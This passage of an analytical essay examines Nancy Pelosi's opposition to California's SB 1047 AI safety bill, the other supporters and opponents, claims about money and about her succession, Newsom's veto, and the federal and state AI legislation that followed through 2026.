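Congress left the moratorium out of the defence bill, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. *The Politics of AI Regulation* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the order as targeting state regulation and using federal funding as pressure. Lofgren called the order unlawful in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025), and said that Trump should work with Congress on a federal standard if he wanted to deal with contradictory state laws.

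A month later, Lofgren (2026) went further in *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, telling a House hearing that without a federal framework "we should be encouraging states to experiment" and that Congress should not preempt them "while we twiddle our thumbs". In August 2024, when there was also no federal framework, she had told California to defer to Congress.

She did not retract her opposition to SB 1047. At the same hearing, she said some California bills had deserved the vetoes they received from the governor "with the support of the delegation". She did not name any, but SB 1047 fits the description. Her reason was that those bills "were not appropriate", which is a judgment on their content. A person can consistently hold that states should regulate AI and that SB 1047 did it badly. That position does not depend on the argument about deference that she and Eshoo made to Rivas, which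 Lofgren had in effect abandoned by 2026.

### The states go on legislating

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June, six months after Trump's warning, that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his order. New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws on the largest developers, and both laws take effect at the start of 2027.

New York's RAISE Act will apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 allows 15 days for most of these reports. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison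 Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

SB 1047 included both the 72-hour deadline and the yearly audit. California gave them up when it settled for SB 53, but large developers will now face them because other states require them. Newsom's veto therefore spared these companies less than it seemed to in 2024, though the bill's critics mainly objected to other provisions.

The three laws are also a small test of the complaint about patchworks. A company has to track three sets of definitions and deadlines, but the laws require similar things. For example, a developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will also meet a 15-day limit. Tracking the differences is a nuisance for a company with $500 million in revenue, but hardly a reason to stop building models. Fifty such laws, or two that contradicted each other, would be a more serious problem.

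### A federal standard, and what it would replace

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the House task force with Ted Lieu, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have replaced state rules with federal ones. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Large frontier developers would have had to publish frameworks for handling catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations.

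According to a document from Trahan's office, the draft would have "federalized" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but state attorneys general could still have enforced the federal standards. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, concluded that the draft's wording could preempt all three state laws.

Trahan had signed Matsui's letter against a moratorium only six months earlier. She had not necessarily changed her mind, because the signers had objected to blocking state laws "without any meaningful federal alternative", and her draft offered one. In Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, she and Obernolte praised the states' work as serious but argued that the risks of AI "don't stop at state lines". Lofgren and Eshoo had made much the same point to Rivas, but it was more persuasive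 when accompanied by a bill.

On the day of the draft's release, Lieu, Foushee and Gottheimer (2026), in *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI*, said that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Lieu and the other leader of the task force that Pelosi had pointed to in 2024 were now on opposite sides of the main federal proposal. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected to the preemption itself. He told Roll Call that the draft would turn the minimum that state laws now set into a federal maximum and stop legislators from responding to new harms.

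Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would create a single national standard for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The bill-tracking service BillTrack50 summarises the bill as preempting new state obligations on developers in those areas, while leaving states their powers to protect consumers and minors. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

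Peters co-sponsored the bill and praised uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". Of those who signed the 2024 letter to Newsom, he has since done the most to replace state laws with a federal one. The bill is in one respect tougher than SB 1047, which would have required California's attorney general to ask a court to stop a dangerous model.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson that month to delay a recess until the House had passed AI safeguards. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found members of Congress more willing to regulate AI than before, but no promise of a quick result. By early December, more than two years after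 Pelosi had described Congress's review, Congress had still not passed a general AI safety law.

The fight over preemption will continue in the next Congress, where Wiener will hold Pelosi's seat. On 3 December, as representative-elect, he called for "very strong action" on AI (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). If Obernolte and Trahan's approach returns, he will have to decide whether a federal standard is good enough to justify displacing parts of SB 53, the law he wrote after SB 1047 failed.

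## Who took Pelosi's side, and did she affect the outcome?

The day before Pelosi's statement, eight other California Democrats in the House asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it reached him. Zoe Lofgren led them, and the others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Including Pelosi, nine of the 40 California Democrats then in the House were on record against the bill.

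The eight conceded that it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, a San Francisco Chronicle report reprinted by Government Technology. They repeated much of Lofgren's letter to Wiener, including her complaint that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) quotes a further argument, that developers cannot fully control what people do with their products and that trying to certify the results could undermine users' privacy.

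Pelosi cited the letter, but in her statement she did not repeat its complaint about hypothetical disasters or ask Newsom to do anything. Fortune (2024) reported after the veto that she had urged him not to sign, which makes her position look the same as that of the letter's eight signers. The difference had become small by 29 August, when she said on the radio that California should not pass the bill.

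Khanna had also issued a statement, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dates to 13 August. He agreed "wholeheartedly that there is a need for legislation", as SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes him, but thought this bill would be ineffective and would punish "individual entrepreneurs and small businesses". Of all the opponents in Congress, he came closest to Pelosi's position. He was more specific than she was about what regulation should address, naming worker protection, misinformation, deepfakes and the gap between rich and poor.

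San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, a longtime ally of Wiener's, came out against the bill on 26 August. She supported his aim but wanted more time and a solution without "unnecessary bureaucracy". Government Technology's *California AI Bill Attracts Famous Critics, Supporters* reported that her office could not be reached to explain which bureaucracy she meant. By then the bill no longer included the proposed new regulator, although it kept the nine-member board. Wiener replied that they could disagree about AI and keep working together on housing and transport.

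### Companies, investors and trade groups

Google, Meta and OpenAI, which were all building models large enough for the bill to matter to them, fought it. Meta held events against it and wrote to Wiener. OpenAI (2024) sent him its objections on 21 August, signed by its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Its main argument was that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, because weapons risks are a matter of national security. It said states could deal with subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Pelosi, by contrast, had asked California for a law that the nation could copy.

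Kwon still cited Pelosi for support, writing that she and members of the delegation had warned of significant unintended consequences and that "they" had encouraged a veto. But Pelosi had quoted the warning from Li, and the veto request came from the eight delegation members.

Investors made an argument closer to hers. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment and weaken America's lead. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen was among the investors who said they spoke for "little tech". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, shared Lofgren's fear that large companies would stop publishing their models. Wiener defended the bill at Y Combinator's headquarters in late July, but Tan said afterwards that he had not changed his mind.

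Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, probably had the position closest to Pelosi's. Its president, Mark Surman, told Roll Call that the bill would have shut out people building on open-source AI, including universities and non-profits. He also said Mozilla favoured regulation and California had a chance to lead on it. After the veto, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thanked Newsom for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline", a view that is hard to reconcile with Pelosi's call for standards and guardrails.

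Many of the biggest companies sided with Pelosi, which is awkward if she wanted small firms and universities to dominate. Lofgren and Eshoo partly addressed this when they told Rivas that a law binding only a few major firms would let those firms influence the regulators and protect their own power. They suggested finding ways for small firms to meet the same requirements safely. This kind of capture does happen in other industries. But if Google, Meta and OpenAI expected SB 1047 to entrench them, they had a reason to welcome it, and they worked hard to defeat it. That is evidence against the theory, though not proof, since a company can dislike the cost of a rule even when the rule hurts its rivals more.

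Trade groups cited Pelosi's opposition in arguing against the bill. On 29 August, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members include Google and Meta, did so while wrongly calling her the House Minority Leader. Its state policy director then described the bill's goals as "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed", which echoes Pelosi's phrase and adds "ill-executed". The Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) described a veto request from eight organisations as following opposition from Pelosi and others.

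The clearest example of opponents citing Pelosi is a letter sent to Newsom on 6 September by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and 13 other groups, including the National Venture Capital Association. After three pages of argument, the groups cited Pelosi's verdict in the last sentence as their reason for requesting a veto. Earlier in the letter, they wrongly claimed that the bill demanded guarantees and imposed liability "regardless of culpability", when it was based on a standard of reasonable care. OpenAI, CCIA and the California Chamber of Commerce all left out Pelosi's hope that Big Tech would not dominate.

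### Who supported it

Pelosi disagreed with most of her party's state legislators. Democrats held more than three-quarters of the seats in each house, so most of the 48 votes for the bill in the Assembly and the 30 or so in the Senate must have come from them. Wiener's office called the Assembly vote bipartisan.

The industry was divided too. Anthropic, a San Francisco company that would have had to obey the law, told Wiener in July that it could not support the bill unless he removed "rigid, ambiguous, or burdensome rules", according to KQED. Wiener accepted many of the company's amendments. On 21 August, the date of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the new version's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain and stopped short of endorsing it.

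Elon Musk, whose company xAI was training large models, said on 26 August that the decision was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill. He had called for AI regulation for years. He and Senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, openly dislike each other, which makes Musk's support more credible as a judgment on the bill.

### The claim about money

*Californians want controls on AI* (Lovely, 2024), a Guardian article, made the best-known case that money lay behind the opposition. Garrison Lovely, a journalist writing a book on the economics and politics of AI, reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together taken more than $4 million in political contributions from the technology industry, nearly $1 million of it from Google. He added that Lofgren's daughter was a lawyer for Google, and that a partner at Andreessen Horowitz was the first to publish the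 letter from the eight members of Congress.

American law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so "Google" here must mean its employees and its political action committee. All three politicians represented Silicon Valley, where many voters work for technology companies. Donations on this scale would make any politician attentive to the industry, but we can't tell from them whether the donors changed the politicians' views or supported them because they already agreed. These donations also went to other people, and Lovely gives no such figure for Pelosi.

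Lovely's evidence about Pelosi herself is her financial disclosure for 2023, which he says shows that her husband owned between $16 million and $80 million in shares and options in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The range is wide because filers report values in broad bands. Lovely asked whether the investments were a conflict of interest, and Pelosi's spokesperson replied that she "does not own any stocks" and had no prior knowledge of or later involvement in any transactions.

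The reply addresses who trades the shares, but not the conflict of interest Lovely asked about, because Pelosi has an interest in her husband's fortune whoever places the orders. However, the shares are a weak explanation for her statement. The bill's penalties for a first violation would have been trivial for any of the four companies, and SB 1047 probably wouldn't have moved their share prices much. Amazon was also a large investor in Anthropic, which had come round to the amended bill. Nobody has produced evidence that the holdings influenced what Pelosi wrote.

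Li's interests are a more direct problem for Pelosi's case, because Pelosi relied on Li for the only concrete harm she mentioned. Lovely wrote that Li had attacked the bill in Fortune without disclosing that she ran a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz. Li answered a similar complaint after the veto, saying that if having a start-up was a conflict of interest, so was Big Tech's much bigger existing role in these discussions. That is a fair defence of including her in the debate, but readers of her article should still have known about the investor.

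### The claim about the succession

In August 2024 Politico reported a different explanation, that Pelosi might have been trying to damage Wiener. People expected him to run for her House seat when she retired, probably against her daughter Christine, a lawyer and Democratic activist. Pelosi rejected this explanation on the radio on 29 August. "They don't know what they're talking about," she said of Politico, according to KQED, and added that her position had "nothing to do with elections".

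White and Korte (2024) repeated the story in October in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*. They wrote that her intervention "was widely seen as an effort to undercut Wiener", but named nobody who saw it that way. So the claim rests on a plausible motive and unnamed people's opinions. Eight colleagues with no stake in who would next hold San Francisco's seat had objected to the bill a day before she did, Lofgren at length, and Pelosi did not need a family reason to agree with them. But their objections can't explain why she chose to join a fight over a state bill at all, which the succession story would explain.

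Wiener announced his candidacy in October 2025, about two weeks before Pelosi said she would retire. Her camp took it badly, according to Mission Local (2026). On 10 November Christine Pelosi announced that she would run for Wiener's seat in the state Senate instead of her mother's in Congress. The Senate seat was not due for election until 2028 unless Wiener won and vacated it (SFist, 2025), so her best chance of an earlier election depended on his winning.

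Pelosi nonetheless endorsed one of Wiener's opponents, the San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, on 18 May 2026. Wiener was then leading by double digits, according to *Nancy Pelosi puts thumb on the scale in race for her successor* (Miller, 2026). Later that month an interviewer asked Pelosi about him, and *Pelosi finally says what she thinks about Chakrabarti and Wiener* (SFist, 2026) said she sounded angry that he was ahead.

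Pelosi did not give SB 1047 as a reason for backing Chan. AI came up in the race because Wiener's campaign launched a chatbot that imitated Chan and attacked her record. Pelosi called it a "gross misuse" of the technology, according to the Washington Examiner's *As Pelosi’s exit nears, San Francisco Democratic candidates fight*. The chatbot's answers about Chan's accent and background drew accusations of racism and sexism. The campaign took the chatbot down and Wiener apologised.

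Chan conceded on 4 November 2026. Wiener led by 55.5 to 44.5 per cent with an estimated 57 per cent of the vote counted, according to Lopez's *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (2026). CBS News projected him as the winner in *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

The contest is good evidence that Pelosi did not want Wiener to succeed her, but poor evidence of why she opposed his bill in August 2024. Her camp's known grievance was his early announcement, which came 14 months after her statement on the bill. Her endorsement of Chan also went against her daughter Christine's apparent interest, which does not fit the theory that she always acted to advance Christine's career. In *Nancy Pelosi stoops to conquer*, an August 2026 commentary, Nevius still lists a wish to pass the seat to Christine as one possible reason for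 Pelosi's hostility to Wiener. That may be right about her hopes before November 2025, but it remains a guess.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The legislature could have overridden him with two-thirds of each house, but the bill had received only 48 votes in the Assembly, six short of that threshold. The reasons he gave in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) partly match Pelosi's.

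| Subject | Pelosi in August | Newsom in September |
|---|---|---|
| The bill in general | "Well-intentioned but ill informed" | "Well-intentioned", but not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems |
| Innovation | The bill would stifle it, in Li's words | The bill might curtail it |
| Covering only the largest models | Did not discuss it | Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous |
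| How people use a model | Did not discuss it | The bill ignored whether the setting was high-risk |
| Small firms against Big Tech | Wanted small firms and universities to dominate | Did not discuss it |
| Congress | Described its work, but asked California for a better bill | California might well have to act alone, "especially absent federal action by Congress" |
| Who should guide the next step | Li | Li and two other academics |

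Newsom and Pelosi both argued that the bill would hurt innovation, but so did nearly every other opponent. Newsom's main objection, which Pelosi had not raised, was that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". That argument supports rules for smaller developers, the people Pelosi hoped to help. The California Chamber of Commerce had made the same point to him three weeks earlier, complaining that the bill equated a model's size with its risk. Newsom's demand for empirical evidence and his description of AI as "still in its infancy" are closer to Lofgren's letters than to anything Pelosi wrote.

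Newsom rejected the argument that Lofgren, Eshoo and OpenAI had made for leaving the subject to the federal government. He wrote "I disagree" in response to those who said California had no role in regulating AI's implications for national security. He also agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Newsom and Pelosi were closer to each other on this question than to Lofgren, because both wanted California to legislate in some other way.

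On the day of the veto, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to help develop guardrails, and called Li the "godmother of AI". The choice of Li is weak evidence of Pelosi's influence, because Li had interviewed Newsom on stage earlier that year, according to White and Korte, and he did not need Pelosi to introduce them.

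Pelosi's statement was "probably" the death knell for the bill, according to Lovely. White and Korte, who reported on the veto, also saw her intervention as a blow to Wiener and noted that she was close to Newsom. But they called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year, and most of their explanation doesn't involve her. Much of the state's income tax comes from technology fortunes, and Newsom regularly warned against over-regulating the industry. An investor active in city politics told them Newsom was "actually quite risk-averse". Opponents had hired lobbying firms, some with ties to Newsom, and a former Wiener aide thought a politician considering a run for president would be afraid of angering technology donors. Newsom's spokesperson rejected the idea that he had to be either a friend or an enemy of the industry, and pointed to the other AI bills he had signed that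 month.

Newsom had also warned at a Berkeley symposium in May, nearly three months before Pelosi spoke, that California could put itself "in a perilous position" if it over-regulated AI. He would probably have vetoed the bill anyway, but having a famous Democrat on his side made it easier for a Democratic governor to overrule a Democratic legislature. Her phrase also gave lobbyists something to quote. Neither Newsom nor his staff has publicly said that she changed his mind. Her opposition did not stop the Assembly from passing the bill by three to one, even though Lofgren had also personally contacted state lawmakers before a key vote.

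Less than an hour after the veto, Pelosi praised Newsom on X, writing that "AI springs from California". Lofgren also commended him, saying in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the issue belonged at the federal level and that Congress and the administration were "both moving" on it. She did not mention Newsom's refusal to wait for them.

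Wiener called the veto a setback that left powerful companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, he complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had raised none of these criticisms while there was time to amend the bill. The first complaint is a little unfair, since a law can be too strict about some models and miss others. The second is harder to answer because, although Newsom generally does not comment on pending bills, the $100 million threshold had been public for months, and Wiener could have tried to address an objection to covering only large models.

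After the veto, Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote to Pelosi and some other California members of Congress who had opposed the bill. He urged them to lead on national AI policy, starting with protection for whistleblowers at AI companies. According to MacKenzie, in *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*, Carson reminded them that they had supported this part of SB 1047 in an August letter. Lofgren and Eshoo had done so when they wrote to Rivas, but Pelosi had signed neither of her colleagues' August letters and had never said which parts of the bill she would keep.
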